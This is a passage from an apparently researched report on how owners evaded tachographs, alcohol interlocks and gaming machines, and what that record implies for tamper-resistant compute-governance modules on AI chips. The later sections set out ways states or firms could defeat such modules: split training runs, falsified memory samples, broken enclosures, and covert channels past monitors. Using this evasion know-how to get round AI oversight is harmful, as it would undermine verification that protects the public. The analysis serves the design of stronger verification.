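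Researchers in Germany have measured other violations more closely. They visited 50 arcades with local officials and found too many machines in four of them and machines too close together in 12. In a survey, about 35% of players said staff had at least sometimes paid out winnings illegally, bypassing the machine's limit of €500 an hour. The survey included many heavy players, and many people did not answer the question, so 35% is not a reliable national rate. Still, it suggests that paying cash at the counter was much more common than altering a machine. Inspecting the machine, whether in the arcade or in a workshop, would not reveal these payments because they don't require altering it.

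The review also reported that tax auditors found most operators were keeping proper records. A later case shows how an auditor might miss underreporting. Operators submitted printed strips of each machine's takings to the local tax office. BGH (2015), a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes an operator of 37 machines who bought an adapter to fit between the machine and the device that read its data. A dial reduced the printed takings in steps of 10%. He hid 30% of takings on average, and more when business was good. The adapter left the date and approval number on the strip correct and did not alter the machine itself.

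He rented the adapter to another operator for €1,500 a month. Over 11 months the second operator, who had 19 machines, evaded about €81,000 in tax and would have paid €16,500 in rent, a profit of more than €64,000 before the police caught him. The courts sentenced the two operators to three years and to two years and eight months in prison. A third man, who had brought them together, received three years and nine months, partly for possessing an illegal pistol.

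The government had already planned to strengthen the protection of these data. The draft *Entwurf Sechste Verordnung zur Änderung der Spielverordnung* (2013) required PTB to check, from January 2015, that each new type of machine protected its recorded data with up-to-date technology. PTB's *Technische Richtlinie für Geldspielgeräte, Version 5.0* lists both attack scenarios that a security assessment must consider and signs that a machine in use may not be working properly.

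### Machines that were never approved

Instead of tampering with an approved controller, some operators install illegal machines that never had one. *Illegales Automatenspiel* (Bewersdorff, 2025) reports an estimate that 30–46% of the gaming machines in Germany's bars and arcades in 2022 were illegal. If the number of legal machines was still about 180,000, as in 2021, there would have been between 77,000 and 153,000 illegal ones.

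The estimate needs caution. The gaming industry paid for it and benefits if people believe that strict rules drive players to illegal machines. Bewersdorff used to manage subsidiaries of a large gaming company. The estimate also comes from a model of how regulation affects the market, not from a count of machines. Police figures support the upward trend, with cases of illegal offline gambling rising from 363 in 2015 to 1,339 in 2023, though more police attention could explain part of the increase.

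Stricter limits on approved machines plausibly make illegal ones more attractive to some players, and so more profitable to install. A legal German machine limits a player's losses to €60 an hour. In one test, a player on an illegal machine lost €3,000 in four hours. A police expert who examined seized machines estimated that they made an average profit of about €4,000 a month each.

### Why Nevada and Italy had different results

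The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that casino operators rarely alter their machines, because Nevada does not appear to publish the share of casino machines that fail a program check. The American Coin case also weakens any simple division between safe casinos and unsafe bars, since the company's machines were in bars too and Nevada's regulator failed to notice anything wrong for three years.

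There are still good reasons to expect less tampering in a casino. Inspectors can examine hundreds of machines in one visit, whereas German law, as published by juris, allows only two in a bar. A casino can also support security that would be impractical in a café. For games that run from a central server, Nevada requires a secure room with a dedicated camera and a second log that the person entering the room cannot access.

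The risk of losing its licence is probably the strongest deterrent for a casino. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *NGC 13-08 Complaint* states that the Gaming Commission may fine a licensee, or suspend or revoke its licence, for any cause it considers reasonable. A casino that altered a few machines would therefore risk its income from all its other machines and its tables. An Italian operator with a filter in one bar usually had much less to lose, and the ten concession holders had good reason to expect that the state would not shut them all down.

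Nevada mainly checks the program, and a machine has to stop if its program is wrong. Italy relied instead on reports of takings, but its machines could keep taking bets when the reports were false or never arrived. Stopping play whenever the connection failed would have dealt with the 200,000 machines that weren't reporting, but not with the filters, which kept the connection running and changed only the numbers.

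## Devices never fitted and installers who take bribes

Owners can evade a device without tampering by never installing it. In Washington State, most drivers required to fit an alcohol interlock after a drink-driving conviction did not. Owners who do comply depend on a workshop to install the device properly, but by one estimate about 30% of Europe's workshops for paper-chart tachographs had taken part in fraud.

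### Old tachographs and missing ones

In the 1990s European governments could not agree to make hauliers retrofit the digital tachograph, so paper charts would disappear only as firms replaced their trucks. Anderson expected the two systems to coexist for perhaps 15 years. Figures published by the European Commission in 2011 put the fleet with tachographs at six million vehicles, with about 400,000 new vehicles joining each year, so a complete turnover would also take about 15 years. At the end of 2010, more than four years after the digital device became compulsory in new vehicles, only about a quarter of the fleet had one.

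The Commission expected the share of vehicles with digital tachographs to reach 80% by 2020. It expected almost all long-distance trucks to have them by then, because firms replace those trucks sooner. The forecast was roughly right, since 12% of the vehicles officers stopped in 2021–22 still used paper charts. But a dishonest firm could keep an old truck for its old tachograph, and new defences didn't protect against tampering in that truck while it stayed in use.

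The European Union later stopped relying on old trucks being replaced and set the retrofit deadlines of 2024 and 2025, but only for trucks in cross-border work. Owners of the first smart model had two years to replace it, which is the normal interval between tachograph inspections, according to EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport*. A workshop could therefore swap the device during a visit the truck had to make anyway. Nobody appears to have published a count of the trucks that missed the deadlines.

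The tachograph rule began to apply to vans in international transport on 1 July 2026. Less than a week later, German officers checked 26 vehicles near Kirchheim on the A7 motorway and found three vans with no tachograph, according to Trans.info's *Germany fines first vans without smart tachographs after new rules take effect* (2026). They fined the drivers and did not let the vans continue. We don't know how many of the 26 vehicles were vans, so we can't calculate the share of vans without one. A missing tachograph is at least easy to find, because an officer only has to look in the cab.

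German officers had also fined a Polish operator €250 after it fitted a smart tachograph before the deadline to avoid a queue at the workshops. Its driver was not using a card, since EU rules did not yet require one, but the officers held that an installed tachograph must be in use. A competitor that waited until the last day would have avoided this fine, so the case gives firms a reason to delay installation.

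### How many drivers install an alcohol interlock

An alcohol interlock connects a breath tester to a vehicle's ignition and keeps the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. Most American states set the interlock's limit at a blood alcohol level of 0.02%, compared with the usual legal limit of 0.08%. The typical user has a drink-driving conviction and must arrange and pay for the installation. It is a rare example of a device that owners are required to have installed to block their own behaviour.

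Auditors for Washington State's legislature examined the records of 65,782 drivers who were required to install an ignition interlock after convictions between January 2018 and June 2025. JLARC's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026) reports that 27% had completed their time with the device, 14% had one in their car, and 59% had not installed one. The drivers who had not installed one were not necessarily breaking the law, because the requirement applies only to people who drive.

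Other counts give very different shares:

| Place | Group counted | Share with an interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, State Patrol | Drivers under a requirement at one time | 23.6% |
| Washington, JLARC | Drivers convicted since 2018, including those who have finished | 41% |
| New South Wales | Orders whose initial driving ban ended by April 2019 | 69% |
| Queensland, early 2000s | Offenders whom courts referred to a trial | 7% |

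The lowest Washington figure comes from the Washington State Patrol's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance Report* (2025), which lists about 21,000 drivers with a device and an estimated 68,000 without one. Drivers leave this count when they complete the requirement, but those who never install a device stay in it indefinitely because Washington's requirement does not expire. JLARC's 41% is therefore the better measure of what drivers do after a conviction.

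Cost explains part of the shortfall. A device costs about $2,700 a year in Washington, nearly a tenth of the $28,000 earned by the median driver required to have one. The share who install one rises from 30% among the lowest earners to 74% among the highest. Poorer drivers may also be less likely to have a car, which JLARC could not measure, so cost may not account for the whole gap. Distance to an installer made almost no difference to whether drivers installed a device. State aid covers about half the cost but reaches only 11% of the drivers who have a device.

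The low risk of being caught probably matters too. Police usually discover a missing interlock only when they stop the driver for something else. Neither Washington's licensing department nor its State Patrol has a duty to track whether drivers install one. If a driver saves $2,700 a year by not complying and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $54,000 to make compliance cheaper. The 5% is hypothetical, and many people obey the law without doing such sums, but the example shows why a requirement is weak when nobody checks it.

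Washington's law is nevertheless among the strictest in the United States. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving gives it 100 points out of 100 in its *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026). The group's main complaint about other states is that 37 of them let at least some offenders avoid installing an interlock by waiting until the requirement lapses. Washington closed that loophole, but most drivers required to have an interlock there still don't have one.

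Between April and June 2025, State Patrol troopers in Snohomish County listed 2,039 drivers without a device and visited 584 homes. They spoke to 234 people, and another 48 phoned after finding a notice on the door. Of those they reached, 89% said they were not driving. That could be true of many, but someone driving illegally would be unlikely to tell a police officer. Eighteen people went on to seek an installation. The troopers worked 844 hours, or about 47 hours for each of those 18 people.

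New South Wales had a higher installation rate. According to Transport for NSW's *Evaluation of the Mandatory Alcohol Interlock Program* (2024), offenders installed a device in 69% of 10,209 cases, although it cost them A$2,200 to A$2,500 a year. Those who refuse face a five-year driving ban. The two rates are not a fair test of the two laws, because they count different people. New South Wales courts can exempt people who have no access to a car, and its rate excludes those exempted, while Washington's figures include people without a car.

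### Reoffending and evasion

Drivers who install an alcohol interlock reoffend much less while they have it. *The effectiveness of alcohol interlocks in reducing repeat drink driving and improving road safety* (Rahman, 2022) studies first-time offenders in New South Wales, who qualified for an interlock if their blood alcohol was at least 0.15%. Drivers just above and just below that threshold are much alike, so a sharp difference in reoffending between them is probably due to the device. Comparing drivers who install an interlock with those who refuse one would be misleading, because those who agree may be more law-abiding to begin with. Among drivers near the threshold who installed one, drink-driving offences fell by 86% during the interlock period.

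Earlier research found smaller effects in the same direction. Rahman describes a trial in Maryland that randomly assigned 1,387 repeat offenders to an interlock or to the usual penalty. Those with the device were 64% less likely to commit a new offence in the first year. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a recent review of road safety measures, puts the reduction at 15% to 69%.

The evidence is less clear on whether the benefit lasts after the interlock is removed. In the Maryland trial it disappeared. Rahman found a modest lasting effect in New South Wales, and a study in neighbouring Victoria found 18% less reoffending after drivers got their normal licences back. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* (2017) describes a programme in Nova Scotia whose effect also outlasted the device, possibly because it included compulsory counselling. Everyone in its comparison group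 had turned down a voluntary interlock, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Devices that are installed block many starts. MADD collected data from the main manufacturers showing 105,696 blocked starts in Washington in 2025, or about five for each driver with a device. Roughly one in ten involved a driver at or above 0.08%. The number of drunken journeys prevented must be lower, because a driver can fail several tests before one trip or take another car. In New South Wales, 92% of participants failed at least one test, and the average was about 25 failures.

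Taking another car is the simplest way round the device, which controls a vehicle and not a person. The authorities in New South Wales recorded 243 breaches by April 2020:

| Breach | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without an interlock installed | 199 | 82% |
| Interlock not working or circumvented | 29 | 12% |
| Somebody else's breath sample | 9 | 4% |

More than 9,000 offenders had started the programme, and only 38 of the 243 recorded breaches involved a faulty or circumvented device or someone else's breath. The devices have cameras, and a service centre downloads the pictures and test results every two or three months, so using a friend's breath is riskier than using a friend's tachograph card. An offender who drives a car without the device leaves no such record, so the true number of breaches must be higher than 243. The recorded total is also doubtful, because Rahman's study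 elsewhere reports that 292 participants left the programme early for a breach.

The share of drivers who install the device limits what it can achieve. If those who don't install it carry on as before, and both groups would otherwise have reoffended equally often, then

overall reduction = share who install it × reduction while installed

In New South Wales, about 56% of eligible offenders took up an interlock, counting those who never received an order. If the device cuts reoffending by 86% among drivers who install it, the formula predicts an overall fall of 48%. Rahman measured a fall of 43% within three years of sentencing. The match is partly luck, since the 86% applies only to first-time offenders near the threshold and the three years include time without the device. At Washington's uptake of 41%, an equally effective interlock would cut reoffending by 35%. Making it completely effective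 would raise that to only 41%, while matching New South Wales's uptake would raise it to 48%.

### Workshops that help the cheats

An installer can defeat a device before its owner has touched it. In Puerto Rico, insiders sold altered settings for electricity meters, and in Britain, bribed fitters attached tachograph seals that gave way without breaking. Anderson says prosecution was harder because workshops held the seals rather than individual fitters. An investigator could trace a bad seal to a business but might not be able to prove which employee had attached it.

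The European Commission's 2011 assessment estimated that about 30% of the workshops that worked on paper-chart tachographs had a history of fraud. National authorities took particular care to exclude these when they chose workshops from this group for the new digital tachograph. The figure covers any past involvement in fraud, so it does not mean that 30% of workshops were cheating at any one time. It also presumably misses some corrupt workshops that were never detected.

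Even after the screening, police and inspectors' networks questioned whether the approved workshops were trustworthy. They were especially concerned about hauliers whose own workshops calibrated and certified the devices that limited their drivers, a problem that seemed most pronounced in Germany. The Commission proposed forbidding hauliers from owning workshops, but a ban leaves a weaker form of the same conflict of interest. Independent workshops still depend on hauliers for business, and a large customer can take its trucks elsewhere if the fitter is too strict.

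Police in north-western Spain suspect that technical centres colluded with their customers to falsify tachograph calibrations. In June 2023 traffic officers in Pontevedra noticed signs that somebody had altered the calibration of a truck's tachograph, and a special inspection at an authorised technical centre confirmed their suspicion. According to Vigoé, a local news site, the Guardia Civil later identified four haulage firms that it believes were working with three technical centres to falsify calibrations continually. The false settings let the trucks exceed their speed limiters. The firms mainly carried fish and seafood, which has to arrive on time. Ten people came under investigation for falsifying documents, an offence that can bring six months to three years in prison.

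Another Spanish operation involved altered tachograph software. Digital de León's *La Guardia Civil desarticula una organización delictiva dedicada a la manipulación* ("Guardia Civil breaks up a criminal organisation dedicated to manipulation") reports ten arrests and searches of three truck workshops that had allegedly collaborated. The investigation, in Burgos, Murcia and Seville, began with a tip from Europol, the EU's police agency. Inspecting a stopped truck at a technical centre did not reveal the manipulation. Even an honest workshop would therefore have passed these tachographs, although it could have exposed the false settings in the Pontevedra case.

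Workshops also fit seals badly through carelessness. DVSA's *Approved tachograph centre special notice 02-25* (2025) warned British workshops that many vehicles were failing their annual test because of improper seals soon after a calibration. In many cases the fitter had left on a small tab that should have been twisted off. The agency makes the workshop responsible redo the calibration for free and may discipline it. But if bad seals are often honest mistakes, an inspector who finds one has little reason to suspect a bribe.

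### The engineer who checked Nevada's slot machines

Ron Harris worked for years as a technician in the electronics division of Nevada's Gaming Control Board. A New Jersey regulator's record, *Reid E. McNeal*, describes Harris as an engineer who specialised in detecting software and devices for cheating at slot machines. He used that expertise to cheat, allegedly by writing a program that altered the chips in slot machines to give a player a better chance of a jackpot, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*.

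One of Harris's accomplices, Reid McNeal, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay a casino $4,500, his share of one rigged jackpot. In January 1995, New Jersey authorities charged both men over an attempt to win $100,000 at keno, a lottery-like game, in an Atlantic City casino. They had allegedly used confidential information about the game's software. If that information let them win without altering the machine, a check of its program would have found nothing wrong.

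Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating in Nevada. He was sentenced to seven years in prison, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, and became the first former Nevada gaming regulator on the state's list of people barred from casinos. He also accused senior officials at the Board of granting licences under political pressure, but the attorney general's office found no evidence of this.

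American Coin, the company that withheld jackpots, cheated customers whom the regulator was supposed to protect. Harris cheated the casinos while working for the regulator. Locks and seals offer little protection against an inspector like him, who has a good reason to open the compartment and can replace the seal afterwards. A program check is useful only if the people who carry it out and supply the checking equipment are honest. One case is not enough to estimate how many inspectors are corrupt, but it shows that technical skill and years of service don't guarantee honesty.

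### Keeping installers honest

Washington State requires interlock technicians to pass an examination and a criminal history review, and the State Patrol inspects every service centre once a year. The state had 325 certified technicians in November 2024. A record check is cheap and worth doing, but it finds only people with past convictions, not a fitter who will take his first bribe next year. Europe's experience with screening tachograph workshops also suggests that removing known offenders is not enough. The European Commission noted that a workshop can develop a privileged relationship with a haulier after it is approved.

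Workshop cards deal with part of the problem Anderson described, because the vehicle unit logs the work a fitter does with each card. If inspectors find a false calibration, they should be able to identify the card from the log and then look for other trucks whose records include it. But the log records only that somebody carried out a calibration, not that the settings were right. Fitters can lend cards, as drivers do, and altered software could falsify the log.

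The Dutch authorities told the Commission that they picked calibrations at random and called the nearest inspector, who had the workshop repeat the calibration immediately. If the second result differs from the first, the workshop cannot easily blame the driver or later wear, because the truck has not left. The Commission considered such checks more effective than ordinary audits, which rarely catch fraud.

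Random repeats threaten a workshop much more than they threaten any one haulier. Suppose inspectors repeat one calibration in a hundred and always recognise a false one. A haulier with a single manipulated truck has a 1% chance of being caught at each calibration. For a workshop that falsifies n calibrations,

chance of being caught = 1 − 0.99^n

The chance of being caught is 63% after 100 false calibrations and 95% after 300. A workshop that loses its approval also loses its honest tachograph customers, so it has more at stake than the bribe. The Netherlands does not appear to have published how often it repeated calibrations or what it found, so the real deterrent could be much weaker than in this example.

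A second calibration compares settings, so it should catch the kind of fraud police suspect in Pontevedra. It would probably miss altered software that behaves normally during a test. The Dutch practice was in place by 2011, but a few years later Dutch investigators examined five tachographs that had altered electronics or software and had been put into trucks by an approved installer. Somebody would have had to open the devices or compare their programs with the approved version to catch the alterations.

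The second inspector can also be corrupt. Calling the nearest one keeps the truck's delay short, but a workshop with only one inspector nearby will soon know who is coming. Choosing an inspector at random from a larger area would make it harder for the workshop and an inspector to maintain a corrupt arrangement, although the truck would wait longer.

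## What the record suggests for interlocks on AI chips

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built a complete sealed interlock for AI chips, so experience with trucks, meters and slot machines can only suggest how one would fare. Chips should be easier to police than trucks in some ways, mainly because thousands of them often sit in the same building. But a state may own them, and a level of tampering that an electricity company could tolerate might be enough to hide the training of a forbidden AI system.

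### How the module would work

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which grew out of an idea by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. A "guarantee processor" checks what an AI chip is doing, and a secure enclosure around the processor and the chip keeps the owner from interfering. Petrie and colleagues gave an overview of the design in 2025, and Petrie and Aarne examined the technical options.

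In the more robust version, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. Petrie and Aarne call this component the interlock. It can block forbidden work without relying on the AI chip's reports about itself. The module also encrypts data before it leaves the enclosure, so that only other approved modules can use it.

Suppose an agreement limits the amount of computation that may go into one AI model. Each module counts its own chip's operations. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches a list of the counts for every chip that contributed to that data. The receiving module merges this list with its own and keeps the highest count for each chip. Then

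operations behind a result = sum of the highest counts for all contributing chips

If chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the total is 3,000. A single running tally would count A's operations twice and reach 5,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list recording each chip's operations separately would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

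A developer might still split a forbidden training run into several permitted ones, feeding the results of each into the next as if they were ordinary outside data. This would be procedural evasion, much like two drivers swapping trucks halfway. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying the entry of outside data. If each run is limited to 10^26 operations and its results cannot re-enter the system for three months, they estimate that reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

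There are some rules that no module can enforce. Petrie and colleagues point out that a module cannot determine whether someone using AI to search for software flaws wants to repair them or exploit them.

### What can be retrofitted and how mature it is

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add such checks, and three of them could work on existing chips.

| Change | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
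| Software that uses the chip's existing security features | Fastest | Can verify past work, but cannot stop the owner from running other software |
| New firmware, the low-level code inside the hardware | Fast if the manufacturer helps | Physical attacks can defeat the check on which firmware the device loads |
| Added or replaced component in a secure enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Easier to detach than a built-in part |
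| Processor built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | Does nothing for existing chips |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects chips to the rest of the data centre, the most promising component for a retrofit. Other companies can make one, and Amazon already uses its own. But a network card can monitor only the traffic between racks of chips, not the much faster traffic inside a rack, where as many as 72 chips may work together. It could also read samples from a chip's memory, but they warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the samples. A genuine module could then work correctly on false data, just as a genuine tachograph sensor correctly counts false motion.

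The enclosure is also difficult to design, because an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts and the casing has to release that heat while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the top rating under the American standard for tamper-responsive hardware, all protecting small cryptographic processors. Nobody has publicly broken those four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

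If somebody breaks in, the module is supposed to make the chip useless. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports tests of a self-destruct mechanism on an older Nvidia chip. The mechanism clearly destroyed the chip in four of eight tests, and in others it left the chip intact or had no clear effect. It still had to be connected to sensors that reliably detect an intrusion. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the whole design, Davidad divides the problem into six components and acknowledges that some remain unsolved.

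Petrie and Aarne wanted modules to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. Their estimates include 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing methods for a tamper-evident enclosure and 10 to 40 to design a guarantee processor. In 2025 an essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million that would produce a mature prototype, not a product. The essay compares the modules to car odometers, which gave used-car buyers a reason to trust sellers, but the comparison is awkward because winding back odometers is a well-known fraud.

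*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, none of which is a sealed interlock. They include inspections, video tours, document checks and measuring a chip's distance from trusted servers by how quickly it responds. Ansari says governments can use physical inspection now, but cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which include destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible.

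Owners have already defeated a restriction on ordinary graphics chips. In February 2021 Nvidia announced a card that would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, to keep miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted models. The limiter had no secure enclosure, so its failure is evidence against software and firmware limits more than against sealed modules.

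### Guarded sites instead of trusted seals

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes monitoring the cables and doors of a data centre rather than relying on sealed modules. The system is meant for rival states that don't trust each other or each other's electronics.

Devices on the network cables compute a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers. The other side receives only the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the other side picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into isolated computers in the same data centre. These computers repeat the original computation and check whether it was allowed. Both sides and a third party each supply their own computers for this check, and no verdict leaves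 the room unless they agree.

The system depends on physical security. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards would watch who enters the building and which devices they touch. Inspectors would examine random samples of the equipment. Cankaya allows tamper-evident seals, but never as the only layer of defence, because nobody is likely to develop seals soon that can fully guarantee detection of tampering by a highly capable state. The record on earlier devices supports this caution. Specialists defeated all 94 seals in one American study, and the fraudsters in Brazil hid switches in electricity equipment whose seals looked untouched.

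The proposal's own drawback is that it gives up the interlock. Like tachographs, the monitoring devices record what happened. They do not block a forbidden computation the way a prepayment meter cuts off electricity when the credit runs out, so somebody has to notice the violation and respond in time.

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. It is not ready either. The paper lists basic open questions, such as how to install the monitoring devices securely and how to power them. An owner might also smuggle results past them by radio or through the power lines, and preventing this would require filters and jamming equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device for the cables that needs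 no chip trusted by both sides. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they had not yet built it in June 2026.

### Chips compared with trucks, meters and slot machines

Petrie and Aarne take their precedents from nuclear seals, arms control and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The comparison with tachographs, meters and slot machines is this report's own, and the judgements in the last column of this table are inferences from the evidence on those devices.

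| | Earlier devices | AI chips | Chips look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per device | Low for a home meter | Tens of thousands of dollars | Easier to protect, but more tempting |
| Number of sites | Millions of trucks and homes | Hundreds to thousands of large data centres | Easier |
| Time alone with the hardware | Months or years | Constant, unless guards are present | Harder without guards |
| State as the possible cheat | Rarely a concern | The main concern in a treaty | Much harder |
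| Independent quantity to check against | Good for electricity, patchy for trucks | Power use, chip sales, network traffic | Harder than meters, perhaps easier than trucks |
| Who installs | Workshop, utility or factory | Possibly the owner | Harder |
| Whether penalties can bite | Often small or uncollected | Potentially severe for firms, doubtful for states | Easier for firms, harder for states |

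Petrie and Aarne guess that a module could add 1–2% to the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political backing. If the same percentages apply to a chip that costs $30,000, the budget per chip is $300 to $6,000. No electricity company could spend that much protecting one household's meter. But a chip's owner can also spend far more on an attack than the $300 to $1,000 that Puerto Rican households paid for an altered meter.

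Chips also go out of date quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Europe needed about 15 years to replace its truck fleet, so better defences should spread through data centres much faster than they did through haulage firms.

The small number of sites is probably the biggest advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at the upper figure, visiting each site every three months would take 5,300 visits a year, whereas EU officers stop about 1.8 million vehicles a year. The estimate was probably too low even in 2023, and companies have built many more data centres since, but the task would still be small compared with truck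 enforcement.

That advantage applies only to sites the inspectors know about. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody hides them, but they cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to hide one. Inspectors who check modules will not find a chip that never received one, just as Italy's network did not detect the 200,000 gaming machines that operators never connected to it.

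An owner's staff can be alone with the chips at any hour, and they have good reasons to open the equipment. When Meta used 16,000 chips to train its Llama 3 model, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stoppages. If repairs are this frequent, inspectors will find many enclosures that were opened for innocent reasons, just as they find tachograph seals destroyed by steam cleaning. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside each enclosure so that a few failures don't require opening it. Guards who watch the repairs would also help, since a data centre, unlike a truck, can feasibly be guarded.

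The hardest difference to overcome is that a state may be the one cheating. Governments wanted to catch the hauliers, households and casino operators who tampered with the earlier devices, even if some officials took part in the fraud. Under a treaty, the government that controls the police, the courts and access to the building may be directing the tampering. Petrie and Aarne expect it could assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It might also help design or manufacture the module and plant a weakness in it.

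The owner also has reason to fear the module. A haulier doesn't expect the European Union to use his tachograph to wreck his truck, but a state might reasonably worry that a rival could use a module to disable its chips or steal its secrets. Davidad therefore wants owners to be able to verify that a module cannot spy on them, while Cankaya tries to avoid any electronics that both sides would have to trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

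All of this applies less when a government regulates its own companies. A company that tampers with modules has to worry about the police and its own employees, so the evidence from casinos and trucks is a better guide to domestic regulation than to a treaty.

Comparing a data centre's power use with its declared number of chips would work partly like the utilities' energy balance. At about one kilowatt per chip, a site that declares 7,000 chips but draws 10 megawatts is using enough power for roughly 3,000 more. The comparison could expose undeclared chips, but it would be much less useful for detecting forbidden work on declared chips, because permitted work uses power too. An energy balance misses illegal prepayment codes in much the same way.

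Petrie and Aarne think detailed power measurements might help identify the type of work a chip is doing, and an early flexHEG prototype takes such measurements. Cankaya's method, which repeats random samples of the computation, is more direct. If it works, inspectors will have a check that does not depend on the AI chip's own records. Truck inspectors have such a check only where a toll gate or camera records the truck.

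Installation could be a serious weakness if owners fit their own modules. Even independent tachograph workshops took bribes, and an owner who installs the module needs no accomplice. Because the chips are concentrated, a joint team from both sides could supervise the work instead. A site with 10,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 139 racks, so at five racks a day the team would finish in about 28 working days. Bribing the team would mean corrupting people who work for rival governments. The team would also have to check that the owner had presented every chip, since Petrie and Aarne warn that somebody could divert chips before they receive a module.

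Penalties could work well against companies that need a steady supply of new chips. Cutting off that supply after one proven violation would threaten the whole business, much as revoking a casino's licence would. Current American export law does not create such a strong threat. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the companies that build servers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew the buyer meant to divert the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, can fine foreign firms, but criminal cases may depend on extradition. The bureau is also short of money, and Avellar and Grunewald do not expect the $450 million requested for 2027 to fully fix the shortage.

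No court can take away a state's licence for breaking a treaty, so the main penalty is that the other states stop complying too. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game theory model to argue that this could be enough to deter cheating, provided that states detect it before it gives the cheat more than a 75% chance of winning an AI race. The model also assumes that states see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if they develop AI without coordination, and that they don't value winning the race far more than keeping the balance of power.

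### How much tampering an agreement can tolerate

A utility that loses 2% of its electricity to theft can raise its prices slightly and keep operating, because the losses add up gradually and no single household can ruin it. An agreement on AI may fail even if cheating is rare, because one hidden training run could produce the system it was meant to prevent.

The number of chips involved need not be large. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 2,000 is only 1%. Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit of 10^24 operations for training in the draft treaty that includes retrofitted mechanisms. If each of 2,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then

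time to reach the limit = 10^24 / (2,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 million seconds

which is about two weeks. Reaching a treaty's limit is not the same as building a dangerous system, and Cankaya treats the amount of cheating that would matter as an open question. But a rate of tampering that would count as a success for an electricity company could clearly be a failure here.

### How many modules to inspect

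Cankaya gives a formula for random checks. If owners have tampered with a share p of the modules and inspectors examine n of them,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, inspecting 300 modules gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that somebody has tampered with. The formula assumes that an inspection never misses tampering, which was far from true of the earlier devices. Cankaya's calculation does not include sensitivity, but it is easy to add. With a sensitivity of s, the formula becomes

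chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p × s)^n

If inspectors recognise three in ten of the altered modules they examine, 300 inspections have only a 59% chance of success. They would need about 1,000 to bring that back to 95%. Three in ten is an assumption, because nobody knows the detection rate for AI modules. It is not especially pessimistic, given that Dutch inspectors appear to have caught at most 17% of tachograph manipulation when the cheats' methods were ahead of their own.

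The number of inspections needed to find tampering depends on the share of modules that have been altered, so a cheat who needs a fixed number of chips is harder to find in a larger fleet. The table shows how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 2,000 altered modules.

| Chips in the fleet | Share altered | Inspections if none miss | Inspections if they catch three in ten |
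|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 20 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | 100,000 |

Even destructive inspections would be affordable for the smallest fleet. Destroying 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million, or 0.5% of the fleet's value. If the altered chips have to work closely together, as in a large training run, inspectors could also find them more easily by sampling every site than by sampling the world's chips as a single pool.

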